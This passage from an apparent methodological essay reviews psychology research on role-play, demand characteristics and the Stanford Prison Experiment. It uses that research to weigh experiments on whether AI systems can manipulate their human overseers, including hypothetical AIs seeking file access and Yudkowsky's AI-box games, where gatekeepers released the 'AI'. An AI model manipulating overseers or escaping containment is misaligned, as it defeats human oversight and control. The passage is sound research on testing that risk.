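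The researchers then advertised a research assistant's job and interviewed 50 other women, who believed they were applying for it. Interviewers asked 25 of them the three questions, and all 25 answered every one. About a third politely asked why the interviewer wanted to know, but most of these waited until the end of the interview. With only 25 women, the true rate of refusal could be as high as about 11%, still far below 68%.

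The women who imagined the interview also expected the wrong emotion. Of these women, 27% thought they would feel angry and 2% thought they would feel afraid, whereas 16% of the real applicants reported anger and 40% reported some fear. Applicants who were more afraid were less likely to confront the interviewer, and anger made no difference. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, a study of moral dilemmas, describes a "hot/cold empathy gap" that could explain this. Calm people mispredict how emotion will change their behaviour, probably without knowing it.

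The applicants were not perfectly matched to the women who filled in the questionnaire. Some were older, and all had volunteered for a job interview, so they may have differed in other ways. The applicants also had a job to lose, but that pressure is part of what the questionnaire did not capture. An overseer may likewise depend on the goodwill of people who want the AI's work approved, and may not think of that dependence when answering a survey.

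Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange (2012) found a similar gap when people could also report misconduct. An experimenter asked 149 participants to write a message for a dubious study of sensory deprivation. They could comply, refuse, or report the request to an ethics committee by putting a form in a mailbox. 77% complied, 14% refused and 9% reported it. When the researchers asked 138 other people what they would do, only 4% thought they would comply.

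The researchers had already excluded 11 people who were suspicious of the study, so the 77% figure is for people who seemed to take the request at face value. The personality measures did not distinguish those who complied from those who refused or reported. If an organisation counts on its staff to raise the alarm about an AI, their sincere assurance that they would do so is poor evidence that they will, and a personality test may not identify those who would.

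Real stakes can also make people behave worse. FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, gave 20 people £20 each and let them spend up to £1 in each of 20 rounds to weaken or cancel a painful electric shock to another volunteer. They could keep whatever was left, and a random draw could multiply it by up to ten. They believed they were watching the shocks live, but the videos were recordings. They kept £12.52 on average, while another 26 people who only read about the choice said they would keep an average of £1.53.

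Most people did not foresee this. In a survey of 88 people, 74% expected participants to do less harm when the choice was real. But the two versions differed in more than their stakes. People in the hypothetical version read one short description and made one decision, while those in the real version decided round by round, and it may be easier to keep a little money 20 times than to keep all of it at once. In a second study, as the researchers gave people more detail about the imagined choice, their answers moved closer to the real behaviour. This suggests that a detailed role-play will predict behaviour better than a brief survey question.

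In all three of these comparisons, people imagined more resistance or kindness than others showed in earnest. Schechter's role-players, who acted instead of predicting, erred in the other direction by being less careful than people with something to lose. Schechter's result is too uncertain to justify treating a survey of overseers and a role-play as lower and upper limits on how often real overseers would give way. It also comes from a task in which giving way exposed only the participant's own account.

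### Acted conflicts as forecasts of real decisions

The best evidence for role-playing comes from research on forecasting, which compares it with decisions made outside the laboratory. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) opens with a case from New Zealand, in which executives at the power company Contact Energy role-played the managers of competing generators before a new electricity market took shape. The executives ignored the results because the results contradicted their beliefs about how the market would behave. One of the company's managers later said the exercise "had already foretold the future".

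Green tested the method on six real conflicts, using his own data and earlier results from J. Scott Armstrong, the method's main advocate. Most of the role-players were students. Each read a description of one role and then of the conflict, and groups acted out the conflict until they reached a decision or ran out of time. They then chose the outcome that best matched their decision from a list. Other people read about the same conflicts and picked the most likely outcome without acting. The role-plays matched the real decision 64% of the time, compared with 28% for unaided judgement and 37% for experts in game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices). Picking at random would have been right 27% of the time.

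*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts and left out one in which the opposing parties had not met. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight conflicts.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demand support from the Dutch government | 17 | 5 | 29 |
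| American footballers demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 60 |
| Appliance maker proposes selling through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 75 |
| Telephone company tries to buy a rival | 25 | 29 | 40 |
| Managers disagree over a steel investment | 33 | 35 | 59 |
| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute the water of the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 82 |
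| Average | 28 | 31 | 62 |

Role-playing predicted the outcome better than unaided judgement in all eight conflicts. In the first three, unaided judgement did worse than chance, so the real outcomes must have been surprising. Freedman had doubted that role-playing could reproduce surprising results, but in two of these three conflicts most of the role-plays reproduced the real outcome.

One possible explanation is that acting simply makes people consider each party's point of view. *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2009) tested this by asking people to predict the decisions made in nine conflicts by imagining themselves as the parties, without acting. Naval postgraduate students were right 31% of the time and second-year university students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups who acted out the conflicts reached the real decision 60% of the time.

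So the interaction itself seems to help. Someone predicting the course of a pay dispute has to work out what the union will demand, how the managers will react and what the union will do next, and an early mistake spoils the rest of the prediction. A role-player only has to respond to what the other person has just said, so anger, stubbornness and misunderstanding can arise without anyone having to foresee them. The blog post *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016) summarises a different explanation from George Wright, who suggested that people have experience of conflicts in their own lives but only see its relevance once they are caught up in a role-play.

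On either explanation, we should learn more from having people talk live with a manipulator than from asking them whether they would give in to one. Manipulation also happens through replies that people cannot easily foresee. Both points count in favour of the experiments on AI, in which participants usually deal with a responsive partner.

Erev and colleagues and Paul Goodwin suggested that some types of conflict might suit game theorists better than those in the first study. Green chose the three new conflicts to meet this objection, and 63% of the role-playing forecasts for them were right, against 39% of the game theorists'. Gary Bolton argued that researchers need game theory to design a role-play, because someone has to decide which parties and options to include. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green replied that his commentators' concerns did not threaten his conclusion. Armstrong went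 further in *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), judging that the biases in the first study favoured game theory. He had supplied much of the data, so his support counts for less than an outsider's would.

These replies address whether role-playing forecasts decisions better than game theory. For overseers, it matters more whether role-playing results carry over to real situations. Participants chose from a short list that always included the real outcome, so an accuracy of 62% does not mean that role-players would find the right answer unaided. The forecasts were also of group decisions, whereas an experiment on oversight is about how one person responds to pressure. Role-players can reach the same settlement as a real union and employer even if no individual behaves like his real counterpart.

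*Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment*, Armstrong's review of the evidence, reports that role-playing matched the results of seven out of eight experiments, which supports the third premise. But the review also concludes that role-playing predicts best when two parties in conflict respond to large changes, and manipulation by an AI may not fit that description. The union and the employer both know they are opponents, whereas an overseer may think of a manipulative AI as a helpful colleague. The forecasting studies did not test whether role-players can reproduce that misplaced trust.

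### A virtual victim

Role-players can respond strongly to something they know is unreal. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) put 34 people through a virtual-reality version of Milgram's experiment, with a computer-generated woman as the learner. All of them knew that neither she nor the shocks were real. Twenty-three of them could see and hear her, and she protested and asked to stop. The other 11 saw her only briefly and then received her answers as text, without any protests.

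All 11 people in the text group gave all 20 shocks. Of the 23 who could see and hear her, six stopped early, three of them only before the last shock, after her head had slumped forward. Twelve of the 23 said they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11. Five of the 12 knew Milgram's work well and may have recognised the situation, but the researchers found no significant effect of this knowledge. The group of 23 also showed more physical signs of stress. Two of them later admitted that they had emphasised the correct answers when reading them out, to help her.

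Holmes and Bennett's role-players, by contrast, reported anxiety without the bodily changes that go with it. The vividness of the scene may explain the difference, since Slater's participants reacted less when they did the same task mostly through text. A volunteer who reads an AI's pleas may therefore feel less pressure than one who hears them.

Slater and colleagues had no group that believed the virtual woman was real. Their experiment shows that people can become distressed or refuse to continue without that belief, but not how much more often they would have refused with it. Participants also knew they could withdraw at any time without giving a reason, so the 17 of 23 who continued to the end shouldn't be compared with Milgram's 65%.

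### Why the gap can go either way

A role-play differs from a real situation in several ways, and most of these studies changed more than one at once. Schechter's role-players had nothing to lose, used an unfamiliar account and pretended to be doctors, so we can't tell which of these made them less careful, if any did. Some of the differences would make an overseer more careful in a role-play than in real work, and others would make them less careful.

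Without real stakes, volunteers have less reason to check a request, so a role-play should exaggerate how often overseers give in. But real stakes can also discourage refusal. Schechter and colleagues point out that real customers may have been more eager to log in than their participants were, for example because a bill was due. Overseers may have deadlines and impatient managers. If they get the credit for the AI's output while other people would suffer the damage, their position is much like that of FeldmanHall's participants, and a role-play without stakes will make them look more careful than they are.

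Researchers can add stakes by paying volunteers for good decisions. *When piloting health services interventions, what predicts real world behaviours?* reviews when hypothetical choices match real ones, and lists real consequences among the conditions that improve the match. An experiment on oversight would have to reward finishing the work as well as catching bad requests, because a bonus for caution alone would itself make the volunteers cautious.

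The effect of disbelief depends on what the overseer would fear in reality. Like Geller's detached participants, volunteers who know that no damage will follow may give in more readily than real overseers. But if a real overseer would be afraid to refuse, as the women in the job interview were afraid to object, a calm volunteer will resist more easily than the overseer would.

Real overseers should usually be easier to manipulate than volunteers because they have a lasting relationship with the AI. Schechter and colleagues describe a field test in which Jagatic and colleagues sent phishing emails to students who had not agreed to take part. When the email seemed to come from a close friend, 72% responded, compared with 16% when it came from an unknown address. An operator who has come to trust an AI may similarly approve its requests without checking them, though familiarity could also help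 the operator notice when the AI behaves oddly. Testing operators on the system they already use could show which effect is stronger.

Role-playing also lets people act out of character. A volunteer who would never share her own password may let a fictional doctor do so because the story seems to call for it, while another may enjoy playing a guard whom nobody can sway. Role-playing can therefore make people seem easier or harder to manipulate than they are, depending on how they picture the role. This may explain why the security-conscious doctors in Schechter's study did worst. The researchers suggest that the extra paragraph about the doctor's concerns gave participants more of a part to play, although the difference from the other role-players may well be chance. Geller's instruction to respond as oneself removes some of this freedom and is easy to include.

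## Participants who do what they think is expected

Volunteers in a role-play, unlike real overseers, guess at what the researchers hope to find. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues that suggest an experiment's hypothesis to participants, including campus rumours, the recruitment notice and the experimenter's manner. The procedure can also be a cue. Someone who has to state an opinion before and after talking to a chatbot will realise that the researchers are looking for a change. If participants gave way because of such cues, and not because of what the manipulator said, the second premise of the argument about overseers fails.

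Orne had seen how far volunteers will go to cooperate. To compare a hypnotist's control over people with an ordinary experimenter's, he needed a task that unhypnotised people would soon abandon. Each volunteer received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions on every sheet. The experimenter took away the volunteer's watch and promised to return eventually. The volunteers were still working after five and a half hours, when the experimenter gave up. Volunteers kept going for hours even when they had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces, as instructed on a card. They said afterwards that they had thought the task was something like an endurance test.

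These were informal trials with groups of three or four people, so we can't infer from them how common such diligence is. They do show that volunteers will invent a purpose for a pointless task and work towards it.

### From a cue to a result

A demand characteristic affects a result only if the participant notices the cue, infers from it what the researchers expect, wants to help, and is able to produce the expected behaviour. Orne thought that most volunteers wanted to help because they valued science and hoped to be "good subjects". They often asked him afterwards whether they had ruined the experiment.

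Orne believed that people respond to cues about an experiment's purpose largely without being aware of it. He suspected that the strongest cues convey the purpose without making it obvious. Participants who become fully conscious of what the experimenter wants may try so hard to be honest that they bias the result the other way.

The same behaviour can have different causes. Suppose a volunteer playing an overseer approves an AI's request for access to more files. If the AI misled her about why it needed them, it manipulated her. If she approved because she thought the researchers wanted to show that AIs are persuasive, she was responding to demand characteristics. If she approved because the experimenter told her to, she was obeying, which doesn't require guessing the hypothesis. Or she may have become absorbed in the part and done what she would have done at work. Her approval is evidence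 about real overseers only in the first and last cases, and about manipulation only in the first.

Researchers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. For example, if the recruitment notice suggests that people usually see through AI systems, approvals that come from a wish to help should fall, even though the AI behaves as before. Obeying is harder to separate from helping. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue that participants in the classic obedience studies identified with an authority who presented harmful acts as worthwhile, rather than conforming blindly. Orne similarly held that volunteers put up with boredom and discomfort because they share the experimenter's belief in the research.

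### Orne's pretenders

Orne's best-known remedy was to add a group of people who pretend. In his hypnosis research, he told people who could not be hypnotised to fake hypnosis in front of another experimenter, who met real and pretending subjects in random order and did not know which were which. The pretenders had to use the instructions, the setting and the experimenter's conduct to work out how a hypnotised person would act. They did this well enough to deceive trained hypnotists.

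If pretenders behave just as hypnotised people do, the behaviour alone cannot show that hypnosis caused it, because the cues were enough to produce it. The hypnotised people may still not have been following the cues. As Orne stressed, the pretenders show how much the cues could explain if the hypnotised people had taken full advantage of them.

The same test would be informative for a study of a manipulative AI. For the hiring experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, pretenders would receive private instructions to act as if a manipulative AI had won them over, then read the same profiles and talk to an honest consultant. They would have little trouble, because one candidate is weaker and a person who has been misled will presumably choose that one. Cooperative volunteers could therefore choose the weaker candidate at a high rate without being manipulated, although nothing suggests that Wachowiak's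 volunteers did so.

Researchers could make the behaviour harder to fake by using two equally good candidates and choosing at random which one the AI promotes. Pretenders who never met the biased consultant would then pick that candidate only about half the time. But volunteers who do meet the consultant can still tell from its messages which candidate it is promoting, and those eager to help can choose accordingly. A further group could deal with a consultant that names its candidate and gives no reasons. If the skilled manipulator did no better than this blunt one, its skill would not explain people's choices, and they may have been complying with a preference they took to be part of the study.

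Orne also tested cues by varying them while keeping the rest of the experience the same. Researchers had reported that people deprived of sights and sounds became disturbed, and he wondered how much of this came from the forbidding preparations. He put volunteers in a well-lit room for four hours with a comfortable chair, iced water and a sandwich. They signed release forms and had a red "panic button". Another ten people spent the same time in the same room but had no button and were told that they were only a comparison group. As Orne had predicted, the people with the button were more affected on 13 of 14 measures. In a combined test, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was .001 (one-tailed).

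The design of an oversight experiment can easily hint at what the researchers expect. Volunteers who see a prominent control for reporting the AI can infer that there may be something to report. In Wachowiak's study, some participants received warnings from a warning system, which were bound to suggest that the researchers wanted caution. A real overseer might respond to a warning in much the same way, reasoning that someone thought caution was necessary. The experiment can therefore show that warnings change decisions, but it cannot easily show how much of the change depends on being in a study.

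### The Stanford Prison Experiment

Demand characteristics are hardest to dismiss in the most famous role-play in psychology. In August 1971, Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues turned a basement corridor at Stanford University into a mock prison. In *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison*, Haney, Banks and Zimbardo report choosing the 24 men who seemed most stable from the 75 who answered a newspaper advertisement, and assigning them at random to be guards or prisoners for $15 a day. Ten prisoners and eleven guards took part. Real police officers arrested the prisoners at home. The guards wore khaki uniforms and mirrored sunglasses, and Zimbardo acted as the prison's superintendent.

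The prisoners rebelled on the second day, and the guards put the rebellion down. Some guards then became steadily crueller, with punishments that included push-ups, food restrictions and sexual humiliation. The researchers released five prisoners early because of extreme distress, and Zimbardo ended the planned two-week experiment after six days. Haney and colleagues judged that at least a third of the guards had become far more aggressive than one would expect in a simulation. They attributed this to the situation, since random assignment made it unlikely that crueller men had ended up as guards.

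Random assignment rules out that explanation but not demand characteristics, because all the guards received the same cues. Ali Banuazizi and Siamak Movahedi made this objection in 1975. They described the procedure to 150 students who had not taken part and asked them what the experimenters were trying to show and what would happen. About 81% stated the hypothesis correctly, and about 90% predicted that the guards would be hostile or oppressive.

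This is a version of what Orne called a pre-experimental inquiry, in which people are told about the procedure and guess its purpose without taking part. They therefore can't be inferring the hypothesis from their own behaviour. The numbers show that the guards could have known what the researchers expected, but not that they acted on this knowledge or even thought about the hypothesis unprompted. Students may also have predicted hostility from what they knew about real prisons. Still, the result compares badly with Milgram's, because hardly anyone predicted how his participants would behave, which makes it harder to explain their behaviour as an attempt to meet expectations.

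### What the guards heard from the researchers

The first report on the Stanford Prison Experiment stated that the researchers had intentionally given the guards only minimal guidelines, which were to maintain reasonable order and not use physical violence. Later evidence shows that they were told more. In *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty*, Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel quote a briefing in which Zimbardo told the guards that they could create boredom, some fear and a sense that "their life is totally controlled by us". In a 1972 interview, he said that he had "trained the guards". Decades later, the psychologist Jared Bartels showed the briefing to new participants. According to Scientific American's *Rethinking the infamous Stanford Prison Experiment*, they thought it called for them to be hostile and oppressive as guards.

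In-Mind's *Doing ill for ‘the greater good’* describes an 18-minute recording in the Stanford archive of a meeting between John Mark, a guard who held back, and David Jaffe, the student who played the warden. Jaffe told Mark that every guard had to be a "tough guard", and that making the place seem like a prison depended largely on how the guards behaved. Mark did not have to infer what the researchers wanted, and Jaffe justified the request by appealing to the success of the experiment.

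For *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), Thibault Le Texier used the experiment's archive and interviews with 15 participants. He concluded that the guards had received precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners, and that participants were almost never completely absorbed in the situation. He also found that the researchers had not told the guards that they were subjects. The experiment borrowed from a mock prison that Jaffe and other students had set up three months earlier.

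The original report supports him on this last point, since Haney and colleagues wrote that the guards generally thought the study was about the prisoners. A guard who believed this had reason to see himself as the researchers' assistant, and to see treating prisoners harshly as a way of helping with the research. Similarly, volunteers in an AI study who think researchers are testing the AI rather than them may approve its requests just to see what it does next or to keep the test running.

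Haslam and colleagues offer a somewhat different explanation from demand characteristics. They argue that people rarely become cruel just because they have a role, but do so when leaders persuade them that they belong to a group with a worthy cause and that harshness serves it. Zimbardo's talk of "we" and "they" put the experimenters and guards on one side and the prisoners on the other. Unlike Orne's explanation, this one also applies to real prisons, where guards have no psychologist's hypothesis to guess at but can be told by their superiors that toughness serves the public.

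Reicher and Haslam (2006) ran the BBC prison study with 15 men for television, and it is often contrasted with the Stanford prison experiment. The researchers banned violence but gave the guards no other direct instructions on how to behave. The guards showed no inclination to be cruel, and the prisoners came to dominate them. The comparison suggests that giving people the role of guard is not enough to make them cruel. But it can't isolate the effect of the guards' briefing, because the two studies differed in many other ways and each ran only once.

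Zimbardo answered his critics in *Statement from Philip Zimbardo* (2018). He rejected the BBC study as a replication because its participants knew that their families and colleagues would watch them, and its researchers often intervened. He considered Jaffe's request mild compared with the pressure that real wardens put on their staff. He said that no guard was domineering during the first two shifts, even after that request, and that this changed only when the prisoners rebelled. Because some guards stayed kind throughout, he concluded that the cruel ones had acted on their own initiative. He also argued that the worst abuses went far beyond playing a tough guard.

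The timing is his best point, because instructions alone do not explain why the guards changed when they did. The variation among the guards helps him less, because Orne expected people to differ in which cues they noticed, and they presumably also differ in how much they want to help. If variation counts against demand characteristics, it counts equally against the claim that the role made the guards cruel, and Haslam and colleagues use it to dispute that claim. The guard whom the prisoners called "John Wayne" showed plenty of initiative, but he used it to play a part. He said he had modelled himself on the warden in the film *Cool Hand Luke* because he wanted to be realistic.

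If pressure from above is normal in prisons, as Zimbardo's comparison with real wardens suggests, a simulation with such pressure may well resemble a prison. But its result can no longer support the first report's striking claim about what the role does without that pressure.

Lovibond, Mithiran and Adams (1979) ran mock prisons in Australia under different regimes, and only guards with authoritarian instructions produced hostility like that at Stanford. Zimbardo takes this as support for his view because the regime mattered more than the men's personalities, while Haslam and colleagues take it as support for theirs because the instructions mattered. Both are right, since a regime consists partly of what guards hear from those in charge. The result counts only against the view that the uniform and the title were enough to produce the hostility.

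The researchers themselves reached a limited agreement in a joint statement, *Dealing with toxic behaviour* (Zimbardo, Haney and colleagues, including Haslam and Reicher, 2018). They called both prison studies valid but "best viewed as one-trial demonstration studies rather than traditional experiments". They accepted that roles, leadership, group pressure and individual differences could all have contributed, and said they had no definitive evidence that any of them had committed fraud. The archival papers of 2019 reopened the argument. Zimbardo and Haney responded in 2020. Le Texier replied in *The SPE Remains Debunked* (2020), but *American Psychologist* rejected his reply, partly for adding too little.

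Even as a demonstration, the experiment shows only that some ordinary young men will mistreat others in a mock prison when the people in charge encourage them to be tough. An experiment meant to show that an AI can manipulate overseers could end up with a similarly modest result. If the briefing tells volunteers to keep the project moving and not to hold up the AI without good reason, many approvals may result from the briefing rather than from manipulation. A real employer may well give the same instruction, and in that case it belongs in the experiment. But a comparison group should then receive the same instruction without the manipulator.

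### How large demand effects are

Economists and political scientists have measured how much participants usually change their behavior to match researchers' expectations, which we cannot learn from the prison experiment. They did this by telling participants what the researchers expected and checking whether the results changed.

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth measured how much people change their behaviour to match what researchers expect. They used 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger. They told one group that they expected people given these instructions to do more of something than usual, and told another group that they expected less. The gap between the groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations. When they instead asked people to do more or less as a favour to the researchers, the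 gap averaged about 0.6. They reasoned that ordinary experiments give weaker hints than these, so the bias in an ordinary experiment should be no larger than the gap.

If about 65% of people in a study give way, a shift of 0.13 standard deviations would be about 6 percentage points, and a shift of 0.6 would be about 29. This conversion is rough, and no one has shown that people respond in conversations with an AI as they do in the economists' tasks. But it suggests that ordinary hints could not account for most of a large effect, while an open request for help could account for much of it.

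Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson found even less evidence that participants do what they think is expected in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019). They repeated five experimental designs from political science with more than 12,000 participants and told a random selection of them what the researchers hoped to find. This did not change the results. Even paying people to respond as the researchers expected did not consistently make them do so.

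A meta-analysis by Nicholas Coles and colleagues pooled experiments that varied what participants were told about the hypothesis. On average, responses shifted towards the hypothesis by roughly 0.2 standard deviations, but the effect varied widely between studies, and in some, responses shifted away from the hypothesis.

These results conflict less than they seem to. De Quidt and colleagues measured whether people gave or worked more, which is easy to do on request. Mummolo and Peterson measured whether the difference in answers between two versions of a survey changed. Someone who sees only one version may not know what the other group sees, which makes it hard to increase the difference deliberately. The meta-analysis covers a wider range of psychological experiments, and participants in some of them could presumably see more easily what to do, or cared more about doing it.

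If a study of AI manipulation has no comparison group and reports only that 65% of participants gave way, that figure includes the effect of any general wish to be agreeable. Comparing the result with a group that does the same task under the same rules, but without a manipulator, cancels out that effect if the wish is equally strong in both groups. The difference between the groups still includes any extra cooperation that the manipulator's presence invites, for example because its messages show which decision would make the study a success.

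The small average effects may not carry over to every role-play experiment. All these experiments stated the hypothesis explicitly, but Orne suspected that subtle cues work better than obvious ones. If he was right, a hint could have a larger effect than an explicit statement. An anonymous person filling in an online form also has little reason to please anyone, whereas the guards at Stanford spent days with researchers who ran their prison, paid them and told them how important their contribution was. A short online chat with an AI is much closer to the online form, but a day-long in-person exercise with a researcher playing the overseer's manager would be closer to Stanford.

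### Asking participants whether they were suspicious

Researchers who deceive participants often ask them afterwards whether they believed the story. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had groups of three divide 12 points over ten rounds, for real money. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was human. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less than those with the human label. At the end, the researchers asked participants whether they had doubted that the players labelled AI were really AI. Of the 2,227 who answered, 204 (9.2%) said they had.

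That percentage may understate doubt among participants who saw an opponent labelled as AI. The researchers asked everyone, but 543 participants had only opponents labelled as human, either because the whole group was or because they themselves were the group's one "AI". If all the doubters came from the remaining participants, about 12% of those who saw an AI opponent doubted the label, which is still a small minority. People who doubted the labels had less reason to treat the players differently, so including them would tend to make the measured gap smaller than the gap among believers. Disbelief is therefore an unlikely explanation of this study's main finding.

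The check is weaker evidence of what the other participants believed. Orne described a "pact of ignorance" between experimenters and participants. The participant realises that knowing too much would spoil her data, and the experimenter doesn't want to lose her data either, so neither pursues the matter. A direct question can also overstate suspicion by planting a doubt that the participant did not have during the game. And someone may fully believe that she is playing against an AI while guessing that the study is about how people treat AIs, which a question about the labels would not detect. Godazgar and colleagues asked participants to identify their opponents' labels before play began, which could have encouraged that guess.

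Orne recommended first asking participants an open question about what the experiment was for, and pressing those who said they didn't know to guess. He thought specific questions should come much later, from an interviewer who did not know how the participant had behaved. He found that most students had formed very definite ideas by then.

Excluding participants who say they were suspicious can distort the result, because their answers may depend on what they did, as with the question of who believed in Milgram's shocks. Suppose 60 of 100 volunteers give way to an AI, and 15 say afterwards that they were suspicious, of whom 13 had resisted. Excluding these 15 raises the rate of giving way from 60% to 68%. Researchers should report the result both ways, and measure suspicion before the manipulation starts if they can do so without making participants suspicious.

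Suspicion does not always change behaviour. The Psychonomic Society summarises an experiment by Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch (2019), in which more than 600 people played economic games that involved no deception. Some suspected deception anyway, but the researchers detected no difference between how they played and how the others did. A further analysis favoured suspicion having no effect over it having some effect by more than 30 to 1. People whom researchers had deceived in the past were no more suspicious than others, although critics of deception had feared they would be.

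This is reassuring for studies of how people share money, but it applies poorly to studies of manipulation. Someone who suspects a trick can still divide ten pounds as she otherwise would. But a volunteer who suspects a trick while an AI is advising her will probably examine its advice more closely, which is what an experiment on resistance is meant to measure. If she rejects the advice because she has guessed that the researchers planted a dishonest adviser, her decision looks the same as that of an overseer who noticed that the advice was bad. Asking her to explain her decision before anyone mentions deception would help to separate the two cases, since an overseer who noticed a flaw in the advice should be able to point to it.

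## When the rules decide the outcome, and the AI-box experiment

Volunteers can also give in because the rules leave them little else to do. If overseers in a role-play have to talk to an AI until they approve its request, with no option to refuse and no time limit, almost all of them will eventually approve, whether the AI is a brilliant manipulator or just repeats one sentence. The rules make this result likely whether or not the claim under test is true.

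Few researchers would design anything so crude, so we need a way to measure how far the rules have settled a result. We can use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio well above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 gives us no reason to change our minds. When the rules make a result almost certain whether or not the claim is true, the ratio is close to 1.

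### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Someone thinks there is a 30% probability that overseers are easily manipulated, then learns that most participants in a role-play gave way. Under fair rules, that result has a probability of 0.7 if overseers are easily manipulated and 0.1 if they are not, so the likelihood ratio is 7. Under loaded rules, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.9, so the ratio is only about 1.06.

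To find the new probability, she turns 30% into odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43 to 1, and multiplies them by the ratio. Under fair rules the odds rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Under loaded rules they rise to about 0.45 to 1, or 31%.

| | Fair rules | Loaded rules |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that most give way if the claim is true | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Probability that most give way if the claim is false | 0.1 | 0.9 |
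| Likelihood ratio when most give way | 7 | about 1.06 |
| Probability of the claim after most give way | 75% | about 31% |
| Probability of the claim after most resist | 12.5% | about 18% |

Both experiments could produce the same headline, but the loaded one is more likely to. Repeating the loaded experiment helps very little. Even if every repetition were independent, about 36 of them would all need to give the same result to provide as much evidence as one fair experiment.

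However, rules that favour one result make only that result uninformative. If most participants resist even though the rules push them to approve, the probability of the claim falls from 30% to about 18%. If people give way even though the rules make it easy to refuse, the rules cannot explain why.

### Loaded rules and ordinary control

As an ordinary control, researchers give all participants the same briefing, files and time so that other differences don't obscure the manipulator's effect. These rules don't decide the result as long as participants can still approve, refuse or ask for more information. A rule biases the result when it removes the responses that would have shown the claim to be false, or those that would have shown it to be true.

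The same rule can be fair for one research question and bias the answer to another. A ban on outside advice is reasonable in a study of whether one person can spot a lie, but it biases a study of whether a company's approval process would catch the lie, because asking a colleague is part of that process. The ban is realistic for a night operator who is alone and has five minutes to decide.

Most of the rules that can load a result can do so in either direction:

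| Rule | How it can make giving way more likely | How it can make resistance more likely |
|---|---|---|
| No exit | The overseer must keep talking until she approves | The session ends at a fixed time, and silence counts as refusal |
| No outside advice | The overseer cannot check a claim with anyone | The AI cannot approach a colleague who is easier to persuade |
| One side dictates the facts | The AI's side says that every safety test came out well | The overseer may declare that the AI is hostile |
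| Forced choice | Every available option gives the AI some of what it wants | The overseer can only approve everything or refuse everything |
| One-sided scoring | Leaving the conversation counts as giving way | Only a formal approval counts, even if the AI gains the same access in another way |

In the hiring role-play by Wachowiak and colleagues, a volunteer who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would have chosen the weaker of the two candidates half the time. This doesn't decide the result in advance, but it means the AI's success rate should not be compared with zero.

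### Testing for loaded rules

The most direct check is a neutral control, a comparison group without a manipulator. Suppose 65% of volunteers approve a risky request when a manipulative AI makes it. If 60% also approve when a neutral assistant passes it on, the rules and the task account for most of the approvals. If only 10% do, the manipulator probably caused most of them. Some recent experiments with real models include such baselines.

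A neutral control shows whether the rules matter, but not which ones. To find out, researchers can drop one rule at a time and assign volunteers at random to the different versions. They would need about 170 people in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 65% to 50%. They would also have to drop some rules together. If the rules forbid consulting a colleague and require a decision within a minute, dropping either rule alone might change nothing, because permission to consult is of little use without the time to do it.

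A much easier test is to describe the rules to outsiders, without the conversations or the result, and ask them what will happen. Like the students who foresaw hostile guards in the Stanford prison experiment, they may be right only because they already know something about real cases. They should therefore also predict what would happen if the manipulator had no special skill. If they expect most people to give way even then, they think the rules decide the outcome.

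### Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment

The AI-box experiment grew out of a proposal to keep an advanced AI in sealed hardware, where it could communicate with the outside world only through a text link to its programmers. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, published a web page with a dialogue about whether this would work. One speaker thinks that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than a person, "can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". The other replies that he can always say no, and that he cannot imagine anything even such an AI could say to change that.

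Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private online chat lasting at least two hours. The other player, the gatekeeper, could decide in advance to believe anything he liked, and would receive a small payment if he kept the AI in the box. Nathan Russell played for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 that July. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls winning both games.

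Yudkowsky announced the results on a mailing list, where people asked what they proved. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) answered that people kept saying they could not imagine a transhuman AI persuading them against their will, and that the experiment was meant to show that they were wrong. In another message the same day, he argued more broadly that proposals for a bigger box, such as a sealed laboratory, would be moot if someone could clearly demonstrate that "the humans cannot keep the AI in the box".

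Yudkowsky also distinguished the experiment from role-playing. He wrote that role-players want both sides to have a fair chance, whereas the experiment could legitimately have found that the AI's side had no chance at all. By the definition used here, the AI-box experiment is still a role-play, because the gatekeeper knows that there is no AI and no danger. But the gatekeeper's resistance is real, because he is trying to win a bet against a person who is really trying to change his mind.

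Yudkowsky (2002) presented the detailed rules in *AI-Box Experiments* on 6 July, as a suggested protocol based on his experience of the first two games. The only agreed rules in those games were secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky says he followed the AI player's later rules anyway, but wished he had thought of specifying the gatekeeper's. The written restrictions on gatekeepers therefore cannot explain why Russell and McFadzean released him, although both men may have behaved much as the protocol later required.

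### Whom the rules favour

The written protocol contains rules that help each side:

| Rule | Whom it favours |
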